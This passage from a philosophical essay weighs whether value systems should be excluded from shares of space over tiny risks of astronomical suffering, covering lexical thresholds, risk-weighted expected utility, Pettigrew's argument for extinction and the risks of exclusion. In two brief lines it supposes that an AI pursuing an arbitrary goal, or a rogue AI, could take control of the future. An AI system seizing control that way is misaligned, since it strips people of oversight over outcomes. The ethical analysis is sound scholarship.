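With any finite weight, a value system can pass if it is safe enough. A lexical threshold removes that possibility because it acts like a weight with no upper limit. For someone who compares the chances of unbearable suffering first and uses happiness only to break ties, a 50% chance of a wonderful region can't make up for even a tiny chance of suffering beyond the threshold, so all four value systems lose to the empty region.

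Vinding defends a view of this kind in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*. One of its cases is Dax Cowart, who at 25 suffered severe burns over two-thirds of his skin in a propane explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him against his will for ten months while he begged to die. He later earned a law degree, married and led what he considered a happy life, but he still wished he had been killed instead of treated. Vinding argues that we should not tell people like Cowart that they are wrong. When sufferers judge that nothing could outweigh what they are going through, he argues, preventing such experiences should take priority over everything else.

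An obvious objection is that someone in ecstasy might judge that their pleasure outweighs even the worst suffering. Vinding doubts that such states exist but admits that we can imagine them. He argues that when this judgement conflicts with the sufferer's, we should side with those who are worst off, a moral choice that people who don't already give priority to suffering may not share. He also accepts that a split second of suffering that the victim thinks nothing could outweigh is worse than any length of intense suffering that the victim thinks something could outweigh. He expects long periods of extreme suffering to include moments of the worse kind, so the distinction would rarely matter in practice.

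A lexical threshold can exclude value systems that a veto on astronomical suffering would allow. Suppose the good outcome in the example contains 10^25 happy people and one person whose suffering is beyond the threshold. Most people would call it a success, and so would someone whose veto covered only astronomical suffering. But on a strict lexical view it is worse than an empty region, so a value system certain to produce it would have no claim to a share.

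Under a lexical threshold, the size of D's region also matters. Suppose the region consists of ten billion star systems, each with an independent 1 in 100 million chance of disaster. We would expect about 100 disasters. For someone using a finite weight, the expected loss is the same as before, since each disaster destroys only a ten-billionth of the region's value. But at least one disaster is now virtually certain, and someone who believes in a lexical threshold will object to that however well the other star systems turn out.

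It is hard to say how such a view should deal with risk. If we always minimise the chance of unbearable suffering first, we would reject D in favour of a value system with half its chance of catastrophe and no chance of anything good. We could avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, but then who gets a share would depend on the cutoff. If we ignored anything below 1 in 10 million, only D would pass. At 1 in 100,000, C would pass too.

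### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Cases like Cowart's appeal directly to our sympathies. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a lexical threshold from more abstract premises, most of which many people would accept without having any particular view about suffering. Together, the premises imply that there is a kind of tortured life so bad that adding even one to the world makes it worse, no matter how many good lives we add at the same time or how good they are. Mogensen examines what we would have to give up to avoid this conclusion, and doesn't claim that we should accept it.

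Three of the premises concern the structure of comparisons between populations.

- *Completeness:* for any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity:* if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Separability:* people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better.

The other two premises are about bad lives. One holds that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Denying it normally means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, on which ten billion people in unrelieved agony would be better than some vast number of people whose lives are almost worth living. The other premise is that enough lives not worth living can always outweigh any number of good lives, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

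Mogensen's proof has two steps. The first shows that if some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then so is a single tortured life. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. By separability, we could replace the tortured lives one at a time with a million slightly bad lives each, without ever improving the population. By transitivity, ten billion tortured lives would then be at least as good as 10^16 slightly bad ones, which contradicts the initial assumption.

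By the last premise, for any number of wonderful lives, adding them along with enough slightly bad lives would make things worse. A single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so adding the wonderful lives along with one tortured life must also make things worse.

The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Mogensen can't take seriously giving up transitivity. Giving up separability would mean that whether to have children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He finds it more plausible to give up completeness and accept that some populations can't be compared, but that only weakens the conclusion. Some number of tortured lives would still make the world worse, no matter how many good lives came with them. If that number were ten billion, it would be a tiny fraction of the 10^28 future people expected on one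 estimate Mogensen cites.

The remaining option is to reject one of the premises about bad lives. One could accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as total utilitarians do, and some philosophers don't find it repugnant at all. This would avoid the lexical threshold, but it would still allow a suffering weight of a billion. One could instead hold that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Mogensen describes a theory that gets this result by scoring each life on two scales, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and harms. No quantity of trivial harms can then outweigh a large enough gain in what is important. This seems more attractive than accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, because it is much easier to believe that a great many mild disappointments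 can't outweigh a rich human life than that they could be worse than ten billion lives of agony.

Mogensen thinks the worst consequence of accepting the threshold is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since somebody will almost certainly live a life miserable enough to reach it. But he adds that we could set the threshold at such extreme misery that it's uncertain whether anyone will ever reach it. He also points out that the theory only ranks outcomes, so we might have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the ranking.

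Mogensen's threshold also applies to whole lives, while Vinding's applies to moments of experience. Cowart's months of agony clearly meet Vinding's threshold, but his life may not count as a tortured one for Mogensen, because Cowart considered it happy for decades afterwards. A value system could therefore pass Mogensen's test and fail Vinding's if people under it sometimes suffered unbearably but recovered.

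### Knutsson's limit on imposing risk

A veto could also rest on the idea that it is wrong to impose certain risks on people, rather than on a ranking of outcomes. Knutsson (2025) takes this approach in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies). In the abstract, Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create positive value should "generally" be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, but the paper's conclusion omits "generally".

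Knutsson argues partly from an example about driving. If someone is badly injured and needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, it seems right to drive to the hospital a little less cautiously than usual, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It would be wrong to drive that way just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls the extra pleasure a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad, and regards happy lives in newly settled parts of space as another possible example.

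The risk of settling space is also harder to justify because the people who might suffer can't consent to it and are unlikely to be the people who would benefit. A terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals, so the victims of a terrible future couldn't console themselves that they'd had a good chance of happiness.

This argument is persuasive against anyone who would settle space merely because the expected total of happiness was high. But parents also create people who may suffer and cannot consent, and few of us think they need the kind of justification a reckless driver would need. Knutsson does think that not creating new beings is an exceptionally effective way to prevent suffering. Readers who accept parenthood even when the child's happiness would be a pure benefit have a reason to doubt that the ban on risking harm for such benefits is as strict as the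 driving example suggests. They could still agree that imposing a risk of torture is much worse than imposing a risk of ordinary misfortune.

Knutsson's recommendation is about measures rather than value systems, but we can apply it to the four candidates to see how close it comes to a veto. If the region would otherwise stay empty, giving it to D raises the chance of astronomical suffering from zero to 1 in 100 million, so D fails along with the others, as it would under a veto. If A was instead about to take the region, giving it to D would cut the chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. Knutsson's test would allow this, but a veto would not, because D still isn't perfectly safe. The word "generally" leaves room for further exceptions, and Knutsson holds that imposing risks needs a justification, which sufficiently good reasons can sometimes provide.

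The test may be harder to pass than Knutsson's examples suggest. They include preventing great wars and improving political institutions, which would probably make both extinction and cruelty less likely. However, as Knutsson acknowledges, a species that survives can produce new generations, who may suffer. A measure that saves humanity from extinction could therefore increase the total risk of astronomical suffering even if it makes each surviving society kinder. Judging whether preventing a war passes the test would require comparing the suffering that peace prevents with the suffering that a longer human future makes possible.

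## How moderate risk aversion can favour an empty future

In the examples so far, the people who leave a region empty either ignore probabilities or give suffering far more weight than happiness, but neither is necessary for preferring an empty future. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, assumes that the worst pain is exactly as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, and that a wonderful long future is a hundred times more likely than a terrible one. On these assumptions, even a moderately risk-averse person should prefer early human extinction to a long future.

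Pettigrew responds to longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future and to improve the lives in it. They usually argue for this using the rule that we should maximise expected value. Pettigrew keeps their values but changes that rule.

### Buchak's rule

The replacement is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. Pettigrew introduces it with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 birds against 49, but it seems quite rational for Sheila to choose the first. She values the last fifty birds as much as the first fifty, but she doesn't want to risk a wasted trip.

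To apply Buchak's rule, we list an option's possible outcomes from worst to best. We start with the value of the worst outcome, since we are sure to get at least that much. For each better outcome, we add the improvement over the one below it, multiplied by a number that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With three outcomes worth u1, u2 and u3, from worst to best, and probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the score is

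u1 + r(p2 + p3) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2)

The function r represents the chooser's attitude to risk. It rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If r(x) is x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person has a function such as x^1.5 or x^2, which shrinks small chances of improvement more than large ones. Using an exponent of 2 is like running the gamble twice independently and taking the expected value of the worse result.

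With an exponent of 1.5, the second reserve scores 100 × 0.5^1.5, or about 35, so Sheila would rather have 36 certain birds than an even chance of 100. She would also take 72 certain birds over an 80% chance of 100. An exponent of 1.03 is enough to make her choose the 49 certain birds.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, holds that reasonable people can differ widely in their attitudes to risk. Some care more about making sure things don't go badly, others about keeping a chance that they go very well, and no argument shows that either group is wrong. But she thinks there are limits, and her rough guess is that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of the possibilities five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. An exponent of 1.5 is well within that limit, since it gives the worse half less than twice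 the weight of the better half, while maximin is well outside it.

### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew's unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live like this for a billion years, which totals 10^19 units. In the long miserable future, the same number live in constant pain, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. A middle category covers long mediocre futures and shorter happy ones. The fourth possibility is extinction within a century.

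| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at exponent 1.5 | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^-8 | +3.2 × 10^11 |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | 0.985 | +1.0 × 10^11 |
| Early extinction | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 0.015 | +150 |
| Long miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10^-7 | −1.5 × 10^12 |

Under ordinary expected value, the total is about +10^14, mostly from the first row. With an exponent of 1.5, the total is about −1.1 × 10^12, while certain early extinction would score +10^4.

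The reversal comes from the weights. The best outcome's weight is its probability raised to the power of 1.5, and (10^-5)^1.5 is about 3.2 × 10^-8, more than three hundred times smaller than the probability itself. The worst outcome's weight is 1 minus the probability of avoiding it raised to the same power. That is 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^-7, which is about 1.5 times its probability. So although the long happy future is a hundred times more likely than the long miserable one, it gets only about a fifth as much weight.

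The long future scores below extinction once the risk-aversion exponent reaches about 1.4. Someone that risk-averse would value 38 birds for certain about as much as an even chance of 100, which seems moderate.

Nobody has to choose between extinction and the status quo as a whole, so Pettigrew compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand", but the calculations use the smaller figure.) The other three futures become more or less likely in proportion. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units of expected value. Saving a hundred young children adds around 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of wellbeing. At an exponent of 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation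 ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. Here too, the order changes at an exponent of about 1.4.

The fund does badly because it makes every kind of survival more likely, including the miserable kind. An earlier blog post, *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), argues that safety work can also make miserable survival more likely more directly, because people who imagine horrific uses of a technology to prevent them may produce blueprints for others.

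Philosophers have long objected that negative utilitarians would have to destroy the world painlessly if they could. Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion from values that give happiness its full weight, though in the version published in *The Monist* in 2024 he takes no position on whether this is a reductio of those values.

### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew tests the result by changing the assumptions. Raising the probability of early extinction to one in six, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, or changing the size of the donation's effect makes no difference to the ranking at exponents of 1.5 or more. Counting animals and digital minds adds to both the happiness and the misery that a long future could contain, so it doesn't help the Happy Future Fund much. The ranking could change if art, science and philosophy made the long happy future better than its pleasures alone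 would, and nothing made the long miserable future correspondingly worse. But these goods would have to make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable at an exponent of 1.5, and more than eight times as valuable at 1.6.

The ranking is more sensitive to the odds of a good future if humanity survives. Pettigrew supposes both charities also spend money to improve those odds. In one version, this roughly doubles the chance of the long happy future and divides the chance of the long miserable one by a number n. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher once n is slightly above 1. At 1.7 it ranks higher only when n reaches nearly 5, and at 2 it still ranks lower when n is 9.

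Pettigrew doesn't vary the value of the middling future, although the result depends heavily on it. A value of 10^11 spread over 10^19 years of life is a hundred-millionth of a unit per year, which makes an average year in the middling future worth about a third of a second in the best one. If a year were instead worth a millionth of a unit, or about half a minute in the best future, the middling future would be worth 10^13. Survival would then beat extinction at every exponent up to about 9, far above anything Buchak considers reasonable. Making the long miserable future a hundred times less likely would raise the limit to about the same level.

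Pettigrew could answer that the middling category includes futures in which happy and miserable lives almost cancel out. They may well, but cancelling to within one part in a hundred million would be a remarkable coincidence. If the balance were even slightly worse than that, the middling future would strengthen the case for extinction. So the verdict at moderate levels of risk aversion seems to depend less on the extreme futures than on whether ordinary ones are slightly good or slightly bad.

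### Treating a share as a gamble

Pettigrew writes about the survival of humanity and doesn't discuss who should control which parts of space. But giving a region to a value system is the same kind of gamble, with an empty region corresponding to extinction. We can extend the argument by applying Buchak's rule to the four candidates from the earlier example, where a good outcome is worth +M and a catastrophe −M. We add a fifth candidate, E, with the same odds of great success and catastrophe as Pettigrew's long future. The remaining probability again goes to an outcome worth 0.

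| Value system | Chance of good outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Fails when exponent exceeds about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| C (one's own) | 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 16 |
| D | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 million | 22 |
| E | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |

A moderately risk-averse person would admit A, B, C and D. Even the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable, an exponent of about 2.6, isn't enough to exclude A, which has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. E is 100,000 times less likely than A to cause a catastrophe, but it is excluded because it is so unlikely to succeed.

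Risk aversion works quite differently from a suffering weight. If we multiply suffering by 60, A fails and E passes, because A's good outcome is only 50 times as likely as its catastrophe while E's is 100 times as likely. With an exponent of 1.5 and no extra weight on suffering, A passes and E fails.

Moderate risk aversion would therefore exclude most value systems only if most of them resembled E. They might, because if the Anna Karenina principle is right, a value system could have only a tiny chance of producing a really good future even if its holders were decent and competent. In that case, though, nearly all the probability lies with futures that are neither wonderful nor terrible, and E fails only because the example gives those futures a value of exactly zero. If those futures were worth even a five-millionth of M, E would pass at an exponent of 1.5.

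The size of A's region also matters because, as Buchak points out, attitudes to risk make much less difference to repeated gambles. One person might accept a single coin flip for ten dollars or nothing while another prefers a certain four dollars, but over a long series of flips they would almost always agree, because the flips are nearly sure to average about five dollars. Suppose A's region consists of 10,000 star systems of equal value, each with an independent 50% chance of success and 1% chance of catastrophe. The total is almost certain to be close to 0.49M, so A would score about 0.48M even at an exponent of 10. If the whole region were a single gamble with the same odds, A would score about −0.1M.

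Spreading the risk over many star systems counts against a value system under a lexical threshold, but it is reassuring to someone who is merely risk-averse. Pettigrew's argument therefore applies best to a value system that would make all its colonies alike, so that they succeed or fail together.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far, only risk-averse people have a reason to prefer the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew argues that everyone else may have one too, because we should take account of how the people we put at risk feel about risk. He imagines eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader reaches a stretch where a fall would pull everyone down with her, and she has no time to consult the others. All eight care equally about reaching the summit and about avoiding injury, and they agree about the odds. But five would go on and three would turn back, because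 their attitudes to risk differ. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

This case resembles those covered by Buchak's Risk Principle, which is for decisions made on someone else's behalf. Under this principle, we should use the person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Buchak applies the principle to climate policy, since we don't know how future people will feel about risk. In one of her examples, unrestricted emissions bring a 5% chance of disastrous warming, while strict limits reduce the chance to 1% but make everyone worse off if the disaster doesn't happen. On her figures, a risk-neutral future person would prefer unrestricted emissions, and a risk-averse one with an exponent of 2.5 would prefer the limits. Buchak concludes that we should act as if future people prefer the limits.

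Pettigrew finds the principle too strict. It would require us to refuse a gamble on an acquaintance's behalf if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it themselves. A government could hardly build a nuclear power station if it had to defer to its most cautious reasonable citizen. Pettigrew's alternative applies only when a choice could cause harm. It combines the risk attitudes of everyone who might be affected, giving extra weight to the more risk-averse. Since studies suggest that most people are fairly risk-averse, and Pettigrew expects this to continue, the combined attitude could easily be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

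Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should bind us. On Buchak's own account, a person's attitude to risk is their judgement about how to pursue their goals, which needn't reflect what is good for them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to defer to that judgement unless we are acting as the person's legal proxy or elected representative. Whoever divides up space might be an elected representative, but the future inhabitants won't have voted for them.

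They also ask why cautious people should get extra weight. If someone can complain that we took too much risk on their behalf, someone else can complain that we took too little. Buchak admits that she can't explain the asymmetry, but she thinks it matches how we judge such cases. For example, a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to leave on time. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. This connection might eventually explain the asymmetry, since many people already think that the worst-off have a stronger claim to help.

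Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation of the hiking case is that the leader should avoid significant risks of harm to people who haven't consented. Their explanation also fits cases that cause trouble for a rule about risk attitudes. It seems fine to perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if we don't know how they feel about risk in general. It also seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its cash value. Pettigrew can allow the raffle ticket only by restricting his principle to harmful choices, but then harm seems to explain our judgments more than risk attitudes do.

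This explanation of the hiking case is the better one, but it still leaves some reason to favour an empty region. The future inhabitants can't consent either, and Knutsson's case against imposing risks of severe suffering rests partly on that fact. The explanation does remove the need to guess their attitudes to risk. The word "significant" also allows for a value system as safe as D, unless the possible harm is so large that even D's risk counts as significant.

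### People who may never exist

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues that Pettigrew's method doesn't really respect the attitudes it takes into account. Pettigrew's reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), illustrates the problem with two risk-averse people, Asa and Bea. A safe option gives each of them 2 units of welfare. A gamble gives 5 units to one of them and nothing to the other, depending on the stock market. Both prefer the safe option. But the gamble is certain to produce 5 units in total and the safe option only 4, so someone who cares about total welfare will choose the gamble whatever attitude to risk they adopt.

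Pettigrew accepts this. He argues that total utilitarianism determines how good each outcome is but not which attitude to risk to use, and that we have to justify our choice of attitude to Asa and Bea. They have no similar say over how we value the outcomes. Mogensen, discussing a similar case, objects that this defence would be available whatever attitudes the two people had, so it shows no particular sensitivity to theirs. He thinks real respect would mean assessing each person's prospects by that person's own attitude to risk and then combining the results.

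That method doesn't work for people who may never exist. To assess Asa's prospects, we need to know how well off she is in every possible outcome, but Mogensen holds that in an outcome where she never exists, she has no level of welfare, not even zero. The same problem arises for nearly everyone who might live in a newly settled region. Some philosophers do assign zero welfare to people who never exist, which would avoid the problem, but Mogensen finds this as incredible as assigning a temperature to logic.

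Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise the further difficulty that our choices can determine future people's attitudes to risk. They imagine a parent deciding when to have a child. A child born during the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. A different child, born in the parent's thirties, would be sure of a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Either way, the parent should have done the opposite, because the first child's attitude favours waiting for the safe life and the second child's favours the gamble.

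One possible solution is to judge each option by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it, but this can favour an option that is worse for them whatever happens. Suppose a child would face the same gamble wherever the parent lives, but would grow up cautious in a quiet suburb and adventurous in a hectic city. Under this rule, the parent should move to the city because a city child would mind the risk less, even if the child's life would be slightly worse there however the gamble turned out.

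The same thing could happen with a region of space. A value system that raised its people to love danger would do better on this test than one that offered the same odds to cautious people. Pettigrew tries to avoid such puzzles by saying we should refuse a gamble if every population that might result would be cautious enough to refuse it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold. It is even less likely to hold when a society can shape its descendants' personalities.

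### Reducing misery without ending the future

Even a person who is themselves risk-averse needn't support extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that we could work directly against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the probability of a long miserable future by a given amount by making happy and middling futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. In the region example, if some restriction cut E's chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 50 million without reducing its chance of success, a risk-averse person with an exponent of 1.5 would prefer E under that restriction to an empty region.

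Trying to hasten extinction might also make misery more likely. Hardly anyone expects all of humanity to choose to stop having children, and the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is resigned to failure. The realistic methods, such as a great war, engineered diseases or extreme climate change, could leave survivors in a worse world. This reply is a weaker defence of giving away an uninhabited region, since nobody has to die for it to stay empty.

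The last example is about the rule itself. Suppose there are two planets, ours and a neighbour. There is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias, worth +100 per planet, and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100. An extinct planet is worth 0. With an exponent of 2, the gamble on a single planet scores −2, so a person with this attitude to risk would prefer the planet extinct. Humanity can end itself now, or it can wait for a 50% chance that it becomes possible to reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation from arising there. If it waits, it will still end itself afterwards, whether or not it can reach the other planet.

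If humanity goes extinct now, the other planet is left to its gamble. The 70% chance of utopia gets a weight of 0.7^2, or 0.49, and dystopia gets the remaining 0.51:

0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 100 = −2

If humanity waits, there is a 35% chance of utopia on the other planet, a 15% chance of dystopia and a 50% chance that both planets end up extinct. Utopia's weight is now 0.35^2, or 0.1225. Dystopia's weight is 1 − 0.85^2, or 0.2775:

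0.1225 × 100 − 0.2775 × 100 = −15.5

So extinction now ranks above waiting, even though waiting could only help to prevent a gamble that the same person considers unacceptable. Waiting halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia, but it cuts utopia's weight to a quarter and leaves dystopia with more than half of its weight. This result doesn't depend on the exact exponent. With these odds, a person rejects the gamble at any exponent above about 1.9, and waiting still scores worse up to about 3.3, which is past Buchak's limit.

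Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon Buchak's rule. Defenders of the rule already accept that refusing free information can be rational because it might mislead, but waiting for a new ability carries no such danger. The example also shows that avoiding great risks and preventing great suffering can favour different choices. A strong negative utilitarian, who counts only the 30% chance of dystopia, would wait, because waiting cuts that chance to 15%.

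## The catastrophes that exclusion itself could cause

Excluding a value system also carries risk. Its share of the future may go to another value system, pass to a later arrival or go unused, and the people who lose it may fight to get it back. Any of these could end in astronomical suffering. If the slightest chance of such suffering is enough to rule out giving a value system a share, it should also rule out taking that share away.

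### Where an excluded share goes

The most obvious danger is that an excluded value system will be replaced by a worse one. If liberal pluralists lose a galaxy because they might tolerate a few cruel landowners, and a movement that believes in endless punishment takes it over, the chance of astronomical suffering has almost certainly risen.

An excluded value system's share of the future may not go to any of the other candidates. Tomasik thinks human values will shape the future only if a single authority controls how civilisation evolves, keeps its own goals stable and has designers who care about more than their own gain. Otherwise, the share could go to an AI that pursues an arbitrary goal, or to whichever agents compete best.

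Leaving the share empty could let existing suffering continue, because the region may already contain life. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets, and nobody could send one to a region that was closed to everyone. Tomasik doubts that this is much of a reason to settle space, because we know of no such animals and environmentalists would want us to leave their habitats alone. Life on a planet also uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured the rest could run vastly more minds and would probably add more suffering than it relieved. This is a good argument about what is likely, but it doesn't help someone who tolerates no chance of disaster.

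Keeping a region empty for billions of years would also take guards. Anyone who can keep everyone else out of a galaxy effectively controls it, so the guards' values would have to pass the test too.

Exclusion may need force from the start. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Turner and Hartzell (2004) complain that a leading statement of the precautionary principle doesn't specify who should bear the burden of precautions. Most of the burden of exclusion falls on the excluded, who have good reason to resist. Tomasik expects someone to settle space whatever others want, and expects that stopping them would take extreme measures. The struggle could lead to war and extortion, much as trying to hasten extinction could leave survivors in a worse world.

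Tomasik prefers a bargain in which people who worry about suffering stop opposing space settlement and the settlers take precautions in return. Those who worry about suffering would give up a tiny chance of complete victory for a better chance of getting much of what they want. Tomasik compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies were never the first to cheat.

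This is a persuasive case for bargaining with ordinary settlers. It's much weaker for a group that wants cruelty for its own sake, because a bargain would require the group to give up what it wants. Excluding that group by force might still be less dangerous.

### Ten value systems and one survivor

Passing an excluded share to other value systems also makes them more powerful. Suppose ten value systems each hold a tenth of the available resources. Someone applies the veto rule to them one at a time and divides each freed share equally among those that remain. After five exclusions, the remaining five each hold twice their original share. After nine, the last one holds everything, ten times what it started with. If the harm a value system can do grows in proportion to its resources, its worst case is now ten times larger, so the veto excludes it too and no value system remains.

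The veto would have excluded the last value system even at its original size, so the growth matters more for rules with some tolerance. Suppose ten groups each hold a tenth of the resources, and we accept a worst case up to 20% larger than that of an ordinary group this size. The eight ordinary groups pass, and the two sadistic ones fail. Dividing the sadists' shares among the other eight makes each of those groups, and its worst case, 25% larger, so they all now fail, although their values haven't changed.

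Concentrating the resources also changes the kind of risk. Suppose each of the ten owners has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. There is then about a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the chance that all ten have one is 10^-30. With one owner, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.1%, but a catastrophe would affect all the resources. The expected harm is the same in both cases. As with a region of many star systems, a lexical threshold counts against spreading the risk, while ordinary risk aversion favours it.

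Exclusion lowers the expected harm only when the excluded group is more dangerous than the average of those that take over its share. If one of the ten groups has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and the others 1 in 1,000, excluding the dangerous one cuts the expected harm by almost half. Excluding the others one by one doesn't reduce it further until the last group is excluded and nobody takes over its share.

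Harm may not grow in proportion to resources. A sole owner has no neighbours to fight or threaten, so it might cause less suffering per star than it did as one of ten owners. But a sadistic owner could use every extra star to cause more suffering.

Even with no redistribution, judging the groups separately can give a different answer from judging them together. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson describes a precautionary rule that allows each of several non-interacting chemicals but forbids the whole set. Similarly, a rule that allows any chance of catastrophe below 1 in 500 would admit each of the ten equally safe groups but reject the overall division, which has about a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. To avoid this, whoever hands out shares would have to remember every earlier decision and foresee every later one. Stefánsson acknowledges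 that many other decision rules have similar trouble with harms that add up.

### Manson's objection and the many gods

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson gave a general argument against acting on the mere possibility of catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell explain that he divided every precautionary principle into three parts: the harm to avoid (the damage condition), how well we must understand the link between an activity and that harm (the knowledge condition), and what to do about it (the remedy). In the veto rule, the damage is astronomical suffering, any chance at all meets the knowledge condition, and the remedy is exclusion.

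Manson's "catastrophe principle" requires a remedy whenever an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe. The veto closely resembles it. Manson objects that any remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. Rendall (2017) reports Manson's example in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. Cuts to greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarists to power and end in nuclear war. The catastrophe principle would then require both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

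The objection parallels a reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that we should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and we would give up little by trying, however unlikely it is that God exists. The "many gods" reply is that a different god might punish exactly the people who follow Pascal's advice. *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (Jackson and Rogers, 2019) sets this out in a table of Christianity, Islam and atheism. For atheism, it uses a suggestion from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober that unknown laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. Every choice then has some chance of infinite gain and some chance of infinite loss, so we can't find the best one by multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities.

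Granting a value system a share of the future carries a chance of astronomical suffering, and so does refusing it one. A supporter of the veto could answer that it applies only to granting shares. But the veto is meant to protect possible victims, and they would suffer just as much in a war over exclusion. People who start such a war also can't say that they merely allowed the suffering.

The better reply is that the two chances are rarely equal. Jackson and Rogers imagine two heavens that offer the same eternal happiness, with a 0.000001 chance of reaching the first and a 0.999999 chance of reaching the second. In standard arithmetic both have infinite expected value, but anyone would choose the second. So two options with equal stakes aren't necessarily equally good, even when the stakes are infinite.

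Rendall adds that the stakes in real catastrophes are enormous but finite, so we can compare them using ordinary expected value. We understand how greenhouse gases could cause a disaster far better than we understand how cutting emissions could cause a nuclear war, so we have good reason to cut emissions. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted us to give well-grounded possibilities of disaster, but not fearful fantasies, priority over hopes.

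This seems right, and it gives different answers for different value systems. It is easy to see how a movement committed to endless punishment could cause astronomical suffering, and it takes a more elaborate story to explain why excluding it would be worse. For a pluralism that protects everyone, the dangers of exclusion may be more realistic than the dangers of inclusion. But supporters of the veto can't use this reply, because under their rule the likelihood of a catastrophe doesn't matter. To use it, they would have to require some evidence of danger, and Turner and Hartzell warn that requiring too much would make the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

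### Leaving space to aliens

Tomasik makes this kind of comparison between humans and aliens, who might colonise our region of the universe later if civilisation from Earth doesn't. He thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation, partly because they seem much more empathetic than the average animal, though he notes that people tend to prefer the morals they grew up with.

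Suppose alien colonisation would cause 1 unit of suffering and colonisation under humane values would cause 0.5. Let P be the probability that aliens come if we stay at home. The expected suffering is then 0.5 if we go and P if we stay, so going is better when P is above 0.5.

But humane values may lose control to competition or a rogue AI. Let Q be the probability that this happens, and suppose that colonisation would then be as bad as if aliens had done it. The expected suffering from going is

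Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5

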